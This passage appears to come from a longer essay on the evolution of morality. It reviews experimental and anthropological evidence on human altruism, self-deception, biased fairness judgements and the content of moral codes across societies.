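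A later meta-analysis, *Infants' Social Evaluations Revisited*, combined 181 results from 4,036 children under three and estimated that 64% prefer the kinder character. Its tests detected no publication bias, but larger studies found smaller effects, which is often a sign of it. Results also depended on whether children watched a live show or a film. ManyBabies used films, so it may have tested a weak version of the scene.

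Other scenes may work better. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026) showed infants online videos of puppets that returned another puppet's ball or took it away, in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*. The infants looked longer at the puppet that always helped. But when the puppets behaved out of character one time in five, the preference became unreliable or disappeared. Kitcher's early humans had to deal with companions who were mostly kind but sometimes failed, and infants seem poorly equipped to judge such companions.

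Geraci, Surian and colleagues (2025), in *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions*, tested five-day-old babies. Of 18 newborns, 14 looked longer at a ball helping another up a slope than at a ball pushing one down, for an average of 46 seconds compared with 30. When the pushed ball was a lifeless object, only 6 of 18 looked longer at the upward push. The researchers repeated the first part with 18 more newborns, and again 14 looked longer at helping. Babies this young can hardly have learned about helping, but the samples are tiny, and looking longer at something doesn't necessarily mean approving of it.

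Even a reliable preference for helpers would not show that babies are unselfish, because a completely selfish baby would also benefit from staying near helpful people. Not every sociable primate seems to need the preference. According to *Tonkean macaques do not prefer the helper or the hinderer*, these monkeys showed no preference in the hill test, although chimpanzees and orangutans in other experiments preferred a human who shared food to a selfish one.

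### Helping early and sharing late

In *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees* (2006), Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello tested whether small children help others. A man dropped a clothes peg he was using, or walked into a cupboard door because his hands were full. Of 24 eighteen-month-olds, 22 helped him at least once, usually within ten seconds and before he looked at them or asked for help. They helped much less when he had thrown the peg down on purpose. Three young chimpanzees also fetched things for a person they knew, but did not help with harder problems.

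In a later experiment, Warneken and Tomasello gave some twenty-month-olds a toy each time they helped. These children later helped less than those who had received nothing, which is hard to explain if children help only for rewards. Their parents may still have taught them to enjoy helping. *Early social-cognitive development as a dynamic developmental system* argues that helping develops through interactions with caregivers, and emphasises the role of encouragement and praise early in the second year.

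Helping in these experiments took the children only a few steps. When Margarita Svetlova and colleagues tested children of eighteen and thirty months in 2010, both age groups found it hardest to help when they had to give up something of their own. A fixed concern weight could produce both results. Suppose that fetching a peg is a loss of 0.1 to a child and a gain of 1 to the man. A child with a weight of 0.4 counts his gain as 0.4, so she fetches the peg. If she gives away a sweet, she loses 1 and another child gains 1, which she again counts as 0.4, so she keeps the sweet even though she is no more selfish than before.

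Concern for others cannot explain everything about how children share. In *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies* (2015), Peter Blake, Katherine McAuliffe and colleagues tested 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15 in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. One child in each pair could accept a division of sweets or reject it, leaving both with none. Children in all seven societies began rejecting divisions that gave them one sweet and the other child four by middle childhood. Only children in Canada, Uganda and the United States also began rejecting divisions that gave them four and the other child one, and they did so at a later age.

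Children objected to unfairness earlier and more widely when they were its victims, which looks like good evidence that self-interest comes first. But the children who rejected one sweet were not simply greedy, because a greedy child would have taken it. Sympathy doesn't explain turning down four sweets either, since the other child loses one as well. A child who does this must care about equal shares for their own sake, or about looking fair. Either way, the child is following a rule that corrects self-interest without making anyone kinder, and the differences between societies suggest that children learn it.

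Children believe they should share equally before they actually do so. In a 2013 study called *I should but I won't*, Craig Smith, Peter Blake and Paul Harris gave stickers to American children aged three to eight. Children of all ages said that they and others should share equally, but the younger ones kept more for themselves and correctly predicted that they would. Most children did not give half until they were about seven or eight.

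### What adults do with free money

Economists measure adult generosity with the dictator game. One person receives some money and decides how much to give to an anonymous stranger, who has no say. *Dictator games: a meta study* (Engel, 2011) combined results from 616 versions of the game. On average, people gave away 28% of the money. About 36% gave nothing, 17% gave half and 5% gave everything.

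A selfish person would give nothing, and in the simplest case so would a person with limited sympathy, because nearly everyone values a euro given to a stranger less than a euro kept. Perhaps people give because they value their tenth euro less than the stranger would value his first. If so, being able to take the stranger's money should not make them less generous, because they could already have kept more and preferred not to.

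In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (2007), John List showed that people give less when they also have the option to take. Both players had 5 dollars, and the dictator had 5 more to divide. When dictators could only give, 71% gave something. When they could also take 1 dollar from the other player, 35% gave. When they could take all 5, only 10% gave, though many stopped short of taking everything. The economist Nicholas Bardsley found a similar change in 2008. Much of the giving depends on what counts as decent in the situation. A decent person gives a little when keeping the money is the worst thing she can do, but when she could also take the other player's money, she can feel decent just by leaving it alone.

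People may also give because they know that a researcher is watching. Jeffrey Winking and Nicholas Mizer (2013) had an actor at a Las Vegas bus stop hand strangers some casino chips, saying that he was late for a flight. The strangers could share the chips with another person waiting there. No one who was unaware of the experiment shared any.

The same public can be honest about other people's money. For *Civic honesty around the globe* (2019), Alain Cohn and colleagues handed more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets to staff at banks, hotels and other public places in 40 countries. Staff contacted the owner 40% of the time when the wallet held no money, and 51% of the time when it held about 13 dollars. In three countries, some wallets also contained a key, which mattered only to the owner, and people were more likely to return these wallets. This suggests that they cared about the owner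 as well as about not feeling like thieves. Hume would have expected people to treat free chips and lost wallets differently, since only the wallet clearly belongs to somebody else.

### Is the kindness real?

A psychological egoist can accept all of this and say that people help because it makes them feel better. Philosophers long tried to refute egoism by argument alone. In 1725, Francis Hutcheson argued that our love for people who have been good to us cannot rest on self-interest, because nobody could bribe us to love a villain. John Clarke of Hull replied that "love" might mean only a pleasant feeling towards these people. Egoists can accept that, because their theory is about desires. Tilley (2019), in *Francis Hutcheson and John Clarke on Desire and Self-Interest*, concludes that egoism survives Hutcheson's arguments, but that this does not make Hutcheson's view implausible.

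The psychologist Daniel Batson tried to settle the matter by experiment. He hypothesized that empathy, meaning feelings such as compassion and tenderness for someone in need, makes people want to help that person for her own sake. The obvious egoistic explanation is that people help to relieve their own discomfort at seeing someone suffer. In that case, they should help less if they can simply leave.

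In a study published in 1981, 44 students watched a woman called Elaine apparently receive electric shocks, and Batson's team then asked whether they would take her place. The team had told half of them that Elaine's values and interests were similar to theirs, to increase their empathy. Half of each group could leave after two rounds of shocks, while the others would have to watch all ten. Among those who thought Elaine was unlike them, 7 of 11 offered to take her place if they would otherwise have to keep watching, but only 2 of 11 if they could leave. Among those who thought she was like them, 9 of 11 offered if they had to watch and 10 of 11 if they could leave. The experiments with rhesus monkeys lacked this comparison because the monkeys could not leave the room.

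People can still feel guilty after leaving the room, however, so Batson and his colleagues gave some people a good excuse for refusing to help, such as hearing that most others had refused. People who felt little empathy helped less when they had the excuse, but those who felt a lot helped almost as often as they did without it. To test whether people help for the pleasure of having helped, the researchers arranged for someone else to solve the victim's problem first. People with high empathy were just as pleased as when they solved it themselves.

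Robert Cialdini and colleagues proposed in 1987 that empathy makes people sad and that they help others to cheer themselves up. In their experiment, empathic people helped less if they believed that a drug would keep their mood from changing for a while. Batson's group replied with a study in which empathic participants still helped even though they expected to cheer up soon without helping.

No experiment can exclude every selfish motive an egoist might think of. But egoists have had to replace one explanation with another, while the idea that people sometimes want to help for the other person's sake predicted most of the results without changing. A more practical worry is that many of the experiments used groups of students about as small as those in the Elaine experiment.

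Later work also suggests that people feel empathy when they hear about someone suffering, unless they try not to. *Is Empathy the Default Response to Suffering?*, a 2020 meta-analysis by William McAuliffe and colleagues, covers experiments in which researchers told some participants to imagine a victim's point of view and others to remain objective. Participants told to remain objective felt less empathy than those given no instructions, but participants told to imagine the victim's point of view did not clearly feel more.

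### Ten seconds to decide

David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported in *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* (2012) that people were more generous when they had less time to think. If people were selfish underneath and needed time to restrain themselves, we would expect the opposite. In most of the ten studies, people in groups of four received some money and chose how much to put into a common pot, which the researchers doubled and divided equally. Someone who puts in 1 euro gets half a euro back, while the other three gain 1.50 between them. She therefore loses half a euro to give the others three times as much, the same ratio as in the helping game, so she should contribute if her concern weight is above one third.

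People who decided quickly contributed more. People who had to decide within ten seconds also contributed more than those who had to wait at least ten seconds. Rand and his colleagues later called their explanation the social heuristics hypothesis. It holds that cooperating becomes a habit because it usually benefits people in everyday life, where they meet again and have reputations. On this account, they notice that an anonymous game is different only when they stop to think.

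However, many of the people under time pressure had missed the limit, and the main analyses left them out. Gustav Tinghög and colleagues criticised this in 2013 and reported no effect in experiments with about 2,500 people. In 2017, Samantha Bouwmeester and colleagues published a replication of one of the original studies by 21 laboratories, which had registered their methods in advance. Two thirds of the people under time pressure missed the limit. The results were very different with and without them:

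| Extra contribution under time pressure, in percentage points | Everyone included | Only people who kept to the time rule |
|---|---|---|
| Original study (2012) | 8.6 | 15.3 |
| Replication (2017) | −0.4 | 10.4 |

Leaving out slow people can make time pressure appear to have an effect when it has none. Suppose time pressure affects no one, a third of people are quick and contribute 70% of their money, and the other two thirds are slow and contribute 55%. Random assignment puts the same mixture in both groups, so each contributes 60% on average. If the researchers then drop the slow people from the group under pressure, its average rises to 70%. The other group keeps its slow people, because they can easily wait ten seconds, and its average stays at 60%.

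Including everyone also has a drawback, because people who answered late may not have felt much pressure, which would dilute any real effect. But if pressure had raised contributions by 10 points among the third who met the time limit, and had not affected the rest, the whole group would still have shown a gap of more than 3 points. The replication found no such gap, although it could have missed a smaller effect. Jim Everett and colleagues, also in 2017, used a procedure that excluded few people and still found that those who had to wait contributed less.

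Meta-analyses have not given intuition much more support. Rand (2016) combined 67 experiments that used time pressure, mental distraction and other methods to make people rely on intuition. He found that relying on intuition increased cooperation by 17% when cooperating could not benefit the person later, but made no clear difference when it could. Amanda Kvarven and colleagues (2020) combined 82 experiments with 29,315 people and found a weaker effect, which depended entirely on six experiments that urged people to follow their emotions. Those instructions may simply have suggested being generous. Hanna Fromell, Daniele Nosenzo and Trudy Owens (2020) combined 22 studies of giving, with more than 12,000 people, and found an average effect close to zero.

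An average near zero might hide impulses that differ between situations. *Contextualised strong reciprocity explains selfless cooperation despite selfish intuitions* (2021) describes an experiment in which about 1,600 people either had to decide within five seconds or had to wait before deciding. Those under time pressure contributed slightly less, 62% compared with 65%. In one version of the game, players held the money and could put it into the pot, while in the other it was already in the pot and they could take it out. Cooperation was higher in the first version, by 7 percentage points under pressure but by only 1 point after a delay. The amounts at stake were the same in both versions, so quick decisions seem to depend more than delayed ones on what the situation looks like.

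*The Games We Play* suggests how this might happen. People in a hurry look up less information and begin with what seems most important. In the dictator game, they looked first at their own payoff. In the ultimatum game, where the other player can reject an offer and leave both with nothing, they paid more attention to the other player's payoff. *Time Pressure and In-group Favoritism in a Minimal Group Paradigm* cites research in which only people who already valued others' gains were intuitively cooperative.

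Impulses also change with experience. In the repeated games of *A dual-process approach to cooperative decision-making under uncertainty*, people began each new partnership more cooperatively and then followed their partner's behaviour. The paper reports that refusing to cooperate becomes the intuitive choice in games where most others refuse. A generous first impulse would therefore not prove that human nature is generous. Xunzi's well-trained gentleman, for example, would presumably let his father eat first without thinking about it. A selfish impulse would be just as ambiguous, since people can also learn to look after themselves.

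### The king and the ox

A story from Mencius fits this mixed evidence rather well. A king saw a frightened ox being led to sacrifice, could not bear the sight and ordered his men to use a sheep instead. His subjects thought he was being stingy. Mencius told him that his pity was real, and that he had spared the ox and not the sheep because he had seen only the ox. He added that a king who could pity an ox had enough kindness to look after his people, but had failed to extend it to them.

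The view that people are selfish by nature and restrained by rules is hard to reconcile with toddlers who fetch pegs and students who take Elaine's place when they could go home. Sympathy alone doesn't easily explain the casino chips or the sheep. Limited sympathy fits better than either, as long as we don't assume the amount is fixed, because the share of generous dictators fell from 71% to 10% when only the options changed.

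Rules sometimes have to restrain sympathy as well as extend it to more people, as Mencius hoped the king would do. Batson and colleagues reported an experiment in 1995 in which 60 people heard an interview with a seriously ill child on a waiting list for treatment. They could move her ahead of other children who were in greater need or had waited longer. Of those who had tried to stay objective, 33% moved her up, compared with 73% of those who had imagined how she felt. The second group was not being selfish, since none of them stood to gain, but the other children still needed rules to protect them from being passed over.

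This is the danger Hume saw in the generous father, and it supports his version of the corrective account better than one that starts from selfishness. Still, nearly everyone in these experiments grew up under moral rules, so the results can show which motives those rules now have to correct, but not whether the first rules arose to correct them.

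## Why do people argue impartially and judge in their own favour?

Suppose Ana and Ben ask a friend to settle their quarrel over the 1,000 euros. Ana won't persuade the friend by saying that she wants the money, because Ben wants it too. She needs a reason that someone other than her could accept, for example that people deserve to be paid for the hours they work. Anyone who depends on other people's support is in the same position, whether they want money, meat or an ally in a fight. Even people with entirely observer-centred goals would therefore learn to argue in impartial terms.

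Arguing this way constrains the speaker. In the 1990s the political theorist Jon Elster studied debates in constitutional assemblies, where delegates with obvious interests had to speak as though they had none. He pointed out that a speaker who has appealed to a principle can't easily abandon it when it no longer suits him, because his audience remembers. The principle also can't match his interests too closely, or everybody will see why he chose it. Elster called this effect "the civilizing force of hypocrisy". For example, if Ana did 70% of the work, paying by the hour gives her 700 euros, but it also gives Ben 300, and it will favour him next year if he does the sanding.

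Ana can still judge in her own favour by picking whichever respectable principle suits her. She will probably be more convincing if she doesn't notice she is doing it.

### Four candidates for chief

Yudkowsky explains the advantage of sincere mistakes with an example set twenty thousand years ago. Four equally able hunter-gatherers want to be chief. A blunt man admits he wants the perks. A modest woman wants to serve the tribe and expects to do about as well as anyone else. A deluded man also wants to serve the tribe, but believes he would do far better than his rivals. A liar wants the perks and claims, without believing it, that she would be the best chief.

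Nobody has a reason to support the blunt man, and the modest woman has no campaign promise. The liar makes an attractive promise, but people have evolved to notice lies. The deluded man can make the same promise honestly, so he gathers the most supporters. This example shows only that overrating one's ability is an advantage, because the deluded man really does want to serve the tribe. Yudkowsky extends the reasoning to motives, arguing that someone who wants power but honestly believes he wants it for the good of others will also sound more trustworthy than someone who is pretending.

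In his 1976 foreword to Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*, Robert Trivers argued that if animals deceive one another, selection favours those that can spot deceit, and this in turn favours some self-deception, which hides the signs that would give a liar away. He developed the theory with the psychologist William von Hippel in 2011. A liar has to keep two versions of events in mind and may hesitate or look nervous, while someone who believes his own story avoids both problems. If the truth comes out, people also tend to forgive an honest mistake more readily than a lie.

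One difficulty is that people are bad at spotting lies. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the judgements of more than 24,000 people in 2006 and found that they told lies from truths 54% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. If lies are this hard to detect, the lying candidate should do about as well as the deluded one. Von Hippel and Trivers replied that most such experiments involve strangers with little at stake, whereas our ancestors lied to people who had known them for years. That is reasonable, but those people would also know how well the candidate hunts, so they may not believe his boasts even if he is sincere.

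Listeners could also learn to discount what candidates say. Suppose every candidate overrates himself by a fifth and the tribe corrects for it exactly. Then nobody gains from exaggerating, but an honest candidate would lose, because the tribe would mark her down too. So the bias could persist long after it had stopped fooling anyone.

### Does believing it help?

Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, gave 288 people an intelligence test and told half of them that they could earn 15 euros by convincing an interviewer that they had done well. Before the interviews, everyone privately estimated their chance of being in the top two of a group of four, with a reward for accuracy. The correct average is 50%. People who expected to persuade someone gave 62.0%, and people who didn't know about the interviews gave 57.8%. This difference loses statistical significance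 if one unusually pessimistic person in the comparison group is excluded, but it was larger in a second experiment with 400 people, at 60.8% against 54.4%.

To test whether confidence persuades, the researchers gave the contestants feedback that was wrong one time in four. Contestants who received good news got interviewer ratings about 6 points higher on a 100-point scale, allowing for how well they had actually done. They could say only one sentence, stating their chance of being in the top two, so part of the effect seems to have come from how they looked and sounded. Trivers's theory also implies that sincere belief should matter more when listeners are good at spotting lies. Some interviewers took a short lesson in lie detection, but very few of the contestants they met had received misleading feedback, so that part of the experiment was inconclusive.

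*Strategically delusional* (Soldà, Ke and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar experiment, in which 600 people took a quiz online. Some then wrote an essay to persuade reviewers that they had done well, before estimating their own scores as accurately as they could. Others did these tasks in the opposite order. Those who persuaded first rated themselves about 0.8 of a question higher, relative to their true scores, even though they were now paid for accuracy. Some participants could also check ten answers of their choice. Those who had persuaded first had got 80% of their chosen questions right, compared with 67% for the others.

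Online, the gap came mainly from the other group, who checked harder questions than average, as people should if they want to find out what they got wrong. The gap therefore does not clearly show that the persuaders were looking for flattering news, although persuaders did pick flattering questions in a laboratory version with 100 students. Soldà and colleagues conclude that the added confidence also made people more persuasive, but the direct evidence for this is weaker. Online reviewers gave the persuaders slightly higher scores, but did not clearly overrate them more than they overrated the others.

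A quiz score has a right answer, whereas Ana and Ben disagree about a principle. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) describes a closer case, a study of 473 people at four international debating competitions. The organisers assign each team a side at random, so a debater's side doesn't depend on their convictions, and teams have 15 minutes to prepare. Just before speaking, debaters estimated whether certain factual statements were true. Their answers differed by about 7 points out of 100, depending on which side the statement helped. They also thought that teams arguing the same side in other rooms were more likely to win. Before the debate, they did not clearly give more money to a charity that fitted their side, but afterwards they did.

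An hour of hearing the opposing arguments did not reduce the difference in beliefs, and raising the reward for accuracy from 5 to 50 euros had no clear effect. Experienced judges at the competitions had expected the debaters to be biased, so people in competitive debating know about the problem but cannot avoid it. Still, the effect was only about a fifth as large as in laboratory studies. *Replicating Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (AER 2022)* (Brunetti, Cameron and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the data in several ways and confirmed the main findings, though nobody has repeated the study at new competitions. It also found that debaters who argued for a motion changed their beliefs considerably, while those who argued against it hardly did, a difference that Trivers's theory does not explain.

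Debaters whose beliefs happened to suit their side also received higher scores, as the theory predicts. But this may be only because they knew more arguments for a view they already held.

Some evidence of self-serving beliefs has proved hard to replicate. In 2015 Rafael Di Tella and colleagues reported that people who were free to take more money from a partner persuaded themselves that the partner was corrupt. Verrina (2025) repeated the experiment's main structure with more people and did not find the effect; if anything, beliefs leaned the other way. So people do not distort every belief when doing so would benefit them, and the evidence is better for distorted beliefs about their own merits and their own side of an argument than about other people's vices.

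### One lawsuit, two fair settlements

The best-known evidence of biased fairness comes from a 1995 experiment by Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer, which Hippel and Hoeppner later repeated. Pairs of students read the file of a real lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist had demanded 100,000 dollars from a driver. One student took the motorcyclist's side and the other the driver's, and they tried to settle, losing money the longer they took. Before negotiating, each student guessed what the judge had awarded. They earned a bonus for coming close, so their guesses could distinguish the greedy Ana from the biased one.

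Some students learned their roles before reading the file and others afterwards.

| | Knew their role while reading | Learned it after reading |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the two sides' guesses about the judge | $18,555 | $6,936 |
| Pairs that failed to settle | 28% | 6% |

Differences of this size can prevent a settlement even when neither side is greedy. Suppose that going to court would cost each side $5,000. The motorcyclist will accept up to $5,000 less than he expects the judge to award, and the driver will pay up to $5,000 more than he expects. They can agree only if their expectations are less than $10,000 apart. The average pair that read the file before learning their roles could therefore settle, but the average pair that read it afterwards could not.

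The bias apparently arises while people read the evidence. Once someone knows that he represents the driver, he notices that the motorcyclist was speeding, and later he can't recover the impression he would have formed without a role. This fits the veil of ignorance quite well, except that people must not know their role when they first look at the evidence. Babcock and Loewenstein also describe an easier remedy. When students had to list the weaknesses of their own case before bargaining, the share of pairs that failed to settle fell from 35% to 4%. Telling students about the bias did little, since they tended to assume that it affected the other side.

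### The coin and the hidden payoff

Bargainers who misjudge a lawsuit believe what they say, but Daniel Batson, whose experiments on empathy offer some of the best evidence of unselfish motives, also found people who knew what was fair and avoided doing it. In a study published in 1997, students decided which of two tasks they would do and which another person would do. One task offered a chance to win prizes and the other was dull. The researchers told the students that most people think flipping a coin is the fairest way to decide, and provided a coin. Of 20 students, 10 flipped it in private. Nine of those ten gave themselves the better task, as did nine of the ten who did not flip it.

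A fair coin would favour nine or more people out of ten only about once in a hundred tries. It should have gone against about five of the students, so roughly four of those five must have found some reason to disregard it. Perhaps they flipped again, or decided only after seeing the result which side favoured them. Batson called this moral hypocrisy, wanting to appear moral, to others or to oneself, without making the sacrifices that being moral requires. In a later study, his team labelled the sides of the coin, which made little difference, but when students sat facing a mirror, the results were fair. This suggests that they could cheat only while they avoided comparing their conduct with their standards.

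Batson's team found the pattern several times, but always in small groups. A much larger body of evidence suggests that people are usually more honest. Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond (2019) combined 90 studies in which more than 44,000 people reported the result of a private die roll or coin toss and received more money for some results than for others. On average, people gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. Batson's students, by contrast, did not have to report the toss to anyone, and his experiments may have made it unusually easy to fudge the result. But his findings don't justify concluding that four in five people will ignore a coin toss that goes against them.

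People can also avoid learning that there is anything to feel guilty about. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang (2007) offered people a choice between 6 dollars for themselves and 1 for a stranger, or 5 dollars each. Of those who knew both people's payments, 74% chose the equal split. Others knew only their own payments. The stranger's payments were either the same as before or swapped, so that taking 6 dollars was better for both people. They could click a button to find out for free, but 44% did not. When the two people's interests did conflict, only 38% of the participants chose the equal split.

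A fixed concern weight cannot explain this. Choosing the equal split costs a person 1 dollar and gives the stranger 4, so she will choose it if her weight is above one quarter. If her weight is 0.4, sharing is worth 0.6 dollars to her when there is a conflict. There is an even chance of a conflict, so clicking to find out is worth 0.3 dollars, and she should always click. Only 26% of the informed people took the selfish option, so at least some of the 44% who avoided the information would probably have shared if they had known. They seem to have cared more about not feeling selfish than about the stranger getting the money.

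This result has held up well. Linh Vu and colleagues (2023) combined 22 papers with more than 6,500 participants and found that 40% avoided the information, and that the chance to avoid it reduced generous choices by about 16 percentage points. The explanation that people avoid it to protect their self-image is less secure. Christine Exley and Judd Kessler (2023) tested 6,421 people, some in versions of the game where avoiding information could not protect anybody's self-image. Many people still avoided it, perhaps from inattention or confusion. Self-image mattered, but considerably less than earlier researchers had supposed.

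In the dispute over the boat, Ana might therefore judge in her own favour without inventing any false belief, just by never asking Ben how long it took him to find the buyer.

### Why moral claims sound like facts

When Ana says that hours should count for more than money, it doesn't seem to her that she is reporting a preference. The philosopher Kyle Stanford tried to explain this in *The Difference Between Ice Cream and Nazis* (2018). Someone who likes ice cream doesn't mind if other people dislike it, but someone who objects to genocide thinks everyone else must object too. Stanford argues that people experience moral demands as imposed on everyone from outside, whatever anyone wants, and he calls this externalisation.

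Stanford thinks externalisation evolved because it protects cooperative people from exploitation. If a woman merely liked keeping promises, she would keep them to people who didn't share that liking, and they would take advantage of her. If promise-keeping strikes her as something everyone has to do, she will demand it from others and avoid those who refuse, which makes her a grudger instead of a sucker, in Mackie's terms.

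It isn't clear why she needs a sense of objectivity for this. A serious tennis player avoids partners who fool around, but doesn't think they have an objective duty to practise. Preferring to keep promises, and preferring partners who do the same, would seem to protect the woman just as well. Stanford could answer that if these were two separate preferences, she might stop being choosy but go on being generous, whereas a single demand on everyone links her generosity to her choosiness.

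Another possible explanation comes from a theory of reasoning by the psychologists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber. In a 2011 article and in *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), they argue that reasoning evolved mainly for exchanging arguments, rather than for helping people reach the truth on their own. People give reasons to persuade others, and evaluate others' reasons to avoid being misled. This would explain why people are lazy and one-sided about their own arguments but demanding about everyone else's. In a 2016 experiment, Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and colleagues showed people arguments they had given earlier for their answers to logic problems, but presented the arguments as someone else's. Of those who did not notice the trick, more than half rejected the arguments.

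Mercier and Sperber's theory is not specifically about morality, but it would give people a reason to present moral claims as true or false. Ben cannot refute "I want the larger share", but it gives him no reason to give way. He might come to accept "Hours are what count". People also argue about whether a film is good as though there were a fact of the matter, even when they have no need to test each other as partners. This fits the need to persuade better than it fits Stanford's theory. But people often feel most certain that an act is wrong when they can't think of an argument against it, which Stanford's theory explains better. The two theories are compatible, since making a demand of everyone is both a way to test partners and a way to begin an argument.

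Both would have less to explain if moral claims did not feel so objective. In 2008 Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley found that people treated moral statements as nearly as objective as scientific facts and much more objective than matters of taste, but that their answers varied widely between issues. They were more likely to think there was a correct answer about robbery than about abortion. Thomas Pölzler and Jennifer Cole Wright (2020) asked more careful questions and found that most people did not treat morality as objective in their answers. People may speak about fairness as if it were a fact but not believe this when a researcher asks them to think about it.

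### Can fair words produce fairer principles?

If people must defend themselves in impartial terms while privately favouring themselves, their principles might grow more impartial over time. Speakers would catch each other making exceptions for themselves, biased arguments would fail, and the kind of principle that Smith and Kant recommended would survive. Something like this may happen within a single life. Yudkowsky describes people as moving, while they grow up, towards moral views that are consistent, lack obvious bias and look the same from everyone's position.

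Some political history fits the inference. In 1776 the American Declaration of Independence stated that all men are created equal, although many of its signers owned slaves. In 1848 campaigners for women's rights at Seneca Falls rewrote the sentence to say "all men and women". In 1852 Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, asked an audience celebrating the Declaration what their holiday could mean to a slave. The signers needed a principle broad enough to justify their own rebellion, and others could then hold their successors to it. This is what Elster meant by a principle that a speaker cannot easily abandon.

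But people can also get rid of the inconsistency by giving up the principle. In 1861 Alexander Stephens, the vice-president of the slaveholding Confederacy, said that the founders had been wrong about equality and that the new government rested on the opposite idea. His audience was glad to hear it. A speaker needs reasons that his listeners can share, and if he speaks only to slaveholders, he doesn't need reasons that a slave could accept. He is under pressure to argue impartially only towards the people whose support he needs, much as Hume's property convention covers only people who can make trouble.

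Impartial philosophy is also too old to be just the latest stage of a long development. In the fifth century BCE the Chinese philosopher Mozi taught that people should care for everyone's family and country as they do for their own. He asked his critics to imagine leaving on a journey from which they might not return. Would they entrust their parents, wives and children to a friend who practised impartial care or to one who didn't? Mozi thought even those who condemned his doctrine would choose the impartial friend. His example explains why partial people have a reason to recommend impartiality to others. Yet his school, despite its many arguments, had largely disappeared within a couple of centuries of China's unification in 221 BCE.

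Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels gave the most influential version of the opposite reading, that impartial language mostly disguises people's interests. They wrote in *The German Ideology* in the 1840s that every class that seeks power has to present its own interest as the common interest of society. An experiment by Peter DeScioli, Robert Kurzban and colleagues (2014) shows that even a small stake can affect which of two respectable principles of fairness people prefer. Two people typed paragraphs for a shared payment, and one had to type more than the other. Those who typed more tended to judge that fairness required payment in proportion to work, while those who typed less were more inclined to think that it required equal shares.

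If "cover" means deliberate pretence, however, it is hard to explain why the students in the lawsuit experiment made biased guesses about the judge, which made them less likely to win the bonus. They would have done better to guess honestly and then argue their side. People also don't always drop a principle when it stops benefiting them. In the hypothetical extra round of Weidinger and colleagues' harvesting game, most of those who had chosen behind the veil to help the worst-off kept to that principle.

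Using fairness as cover for self-interest also works only on listeners who already care about fairness. If the friend who settled the quarrel over the boat did not care whether the division was fair, Ana would do better to offer him 50 euros. The need to persuade can therefore explain why people who want more money talk about hours and materials, and why they keep finding that their own contribution matters most, but not why fairness persuaded anyone in the first place. That explanation has to come from the theories on which people gained by choosing fair partners, punishing bullies or taking the same side in a fight. On most of these theories, people first used impartial language to win support, even if it later restrained them.

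## Is there more to morality than restraining self-interest?

People morally condemn one another over sex, food, funerals and disloyalty as well as unfairness, and selfishness does not seem to be the problem in every case. The corrective account's claim about content is that most rules in most moral codes stop people from gaining at others' expense. Anthropologists have described enough codes to give this claim a rough test.

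### Seven rules in sixty societies

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, collected 3,460 paragraphs describing morality in 60 societies from an archive of ethnographies. They regard morality as a set of solutions to problems of cooperation and predicted that people everywhere would approve of seven kinds of cooperative behaviour. The paragraphs contained 962 moral judgements about these behaviours, and 961 were favourable. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired open theft because it showed that the thief was not afraid of anyone.

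| Behaviour | Favourable judgements | Societies where it appeared | What the rule restrains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respecting property | 218 | 90% | Taking what others have |
| Returning favours and injuries | 151 | 72% | Cheating, though it can also require revenge |
| Dividing disputed goods | 17 | 15% | Taking too much |
| Helping family | 214 | 78% | Neglecting relatives, though it favours them over others |
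| Helping one's group | 127 | 73% | Disloyalty, though it favours members over outsiders |
| Being brave | 101 | 53% | Fear, often in war |
| Respecting superiors | 133 | 58% | Defiance by people of lower rank |

Curry and colleagues did not ask which of these rules restrain self-interest, so the last column is only one way of sorting them. The rules about property, reciprocity and disputed goods fit the corrective account best, and they account for about 40% of the favourable judgements. Rules about helping family or group account for another 35%. These restrain the helper, who could have kept the food, but they also tell him to favour some people over others. The coders even counted siding with relatives in a dispute as helping family, and Adam Smith's impartial spectator would be unlikely to approve of taking sides for that reason.

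Deference is harder to classify as a restraint on self-interest. A peasant who obeys his chief is restraining himself, but the chief may be taking half the harvest. The foragers Boehm describes used ridicule and exile to stop people from behaving like such a chief. One society's rule of obedience can therefore protect the selfishness that another society's rules restrain.

These figures do not show what proportion of all moral rules restrain self-interest, because the researchers counted only the seven behaviours they were looking for. They also found rules about laziness, chastity, gossip, purity and what gods and ancestors expect, but left these for later work. The figure for fairness is low partly because the coders looked for cases in which dividing something had settled or prevented a dispute, not the praise for sharing that ethnographers often reported.

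Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the survey to 256 societies by having a computer count words associated with each of the seven values. They acknowledge that this method overestimates. In the original 60 societies, the computer flagged 579 paragraphs as about family duties, but human readers had found such duties in only 110 of them. It also detected fairness in 58% of those societies, compared with the readers' 15%. But the word counts were much the same in the 196 new societies as in the original 60, and they infer that the seven values are about as common there. That seems reasonable, though a word list written for seven values can't detect any others.

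The quoted passages are more revealing than the totals. According to one ethnographer, Greek villagers thought that nobody, not even a brother, could be fair when his own interests were at stake, so they drew lots to rule out favouritism. These villagers apparently believed the corrective account themselves. But Bedouin took pride in stealing an enemy's cattle, and Pashtun adults encouraged children to steal from other houses because it showed self-reliance. Nearly every society has rules about property, but those rules may protect only some owners.

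### Pigs, cows and corpses

In a comment published with the 60-society survey, the psychologist Paul Bloom pointed out that one must show not only that people moralise cooperation but also that they don't moralise other things, and they plainly do. People are outraged at a man for having sex with a pig, but not because they think he cooperates badly. They also care what others do with corpses. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban added the examples of the Indian prohibition on killing cows, which they think has caused hunger, and the prohibition on selling kidneys, which prevents exchanges that could benefit both sides.

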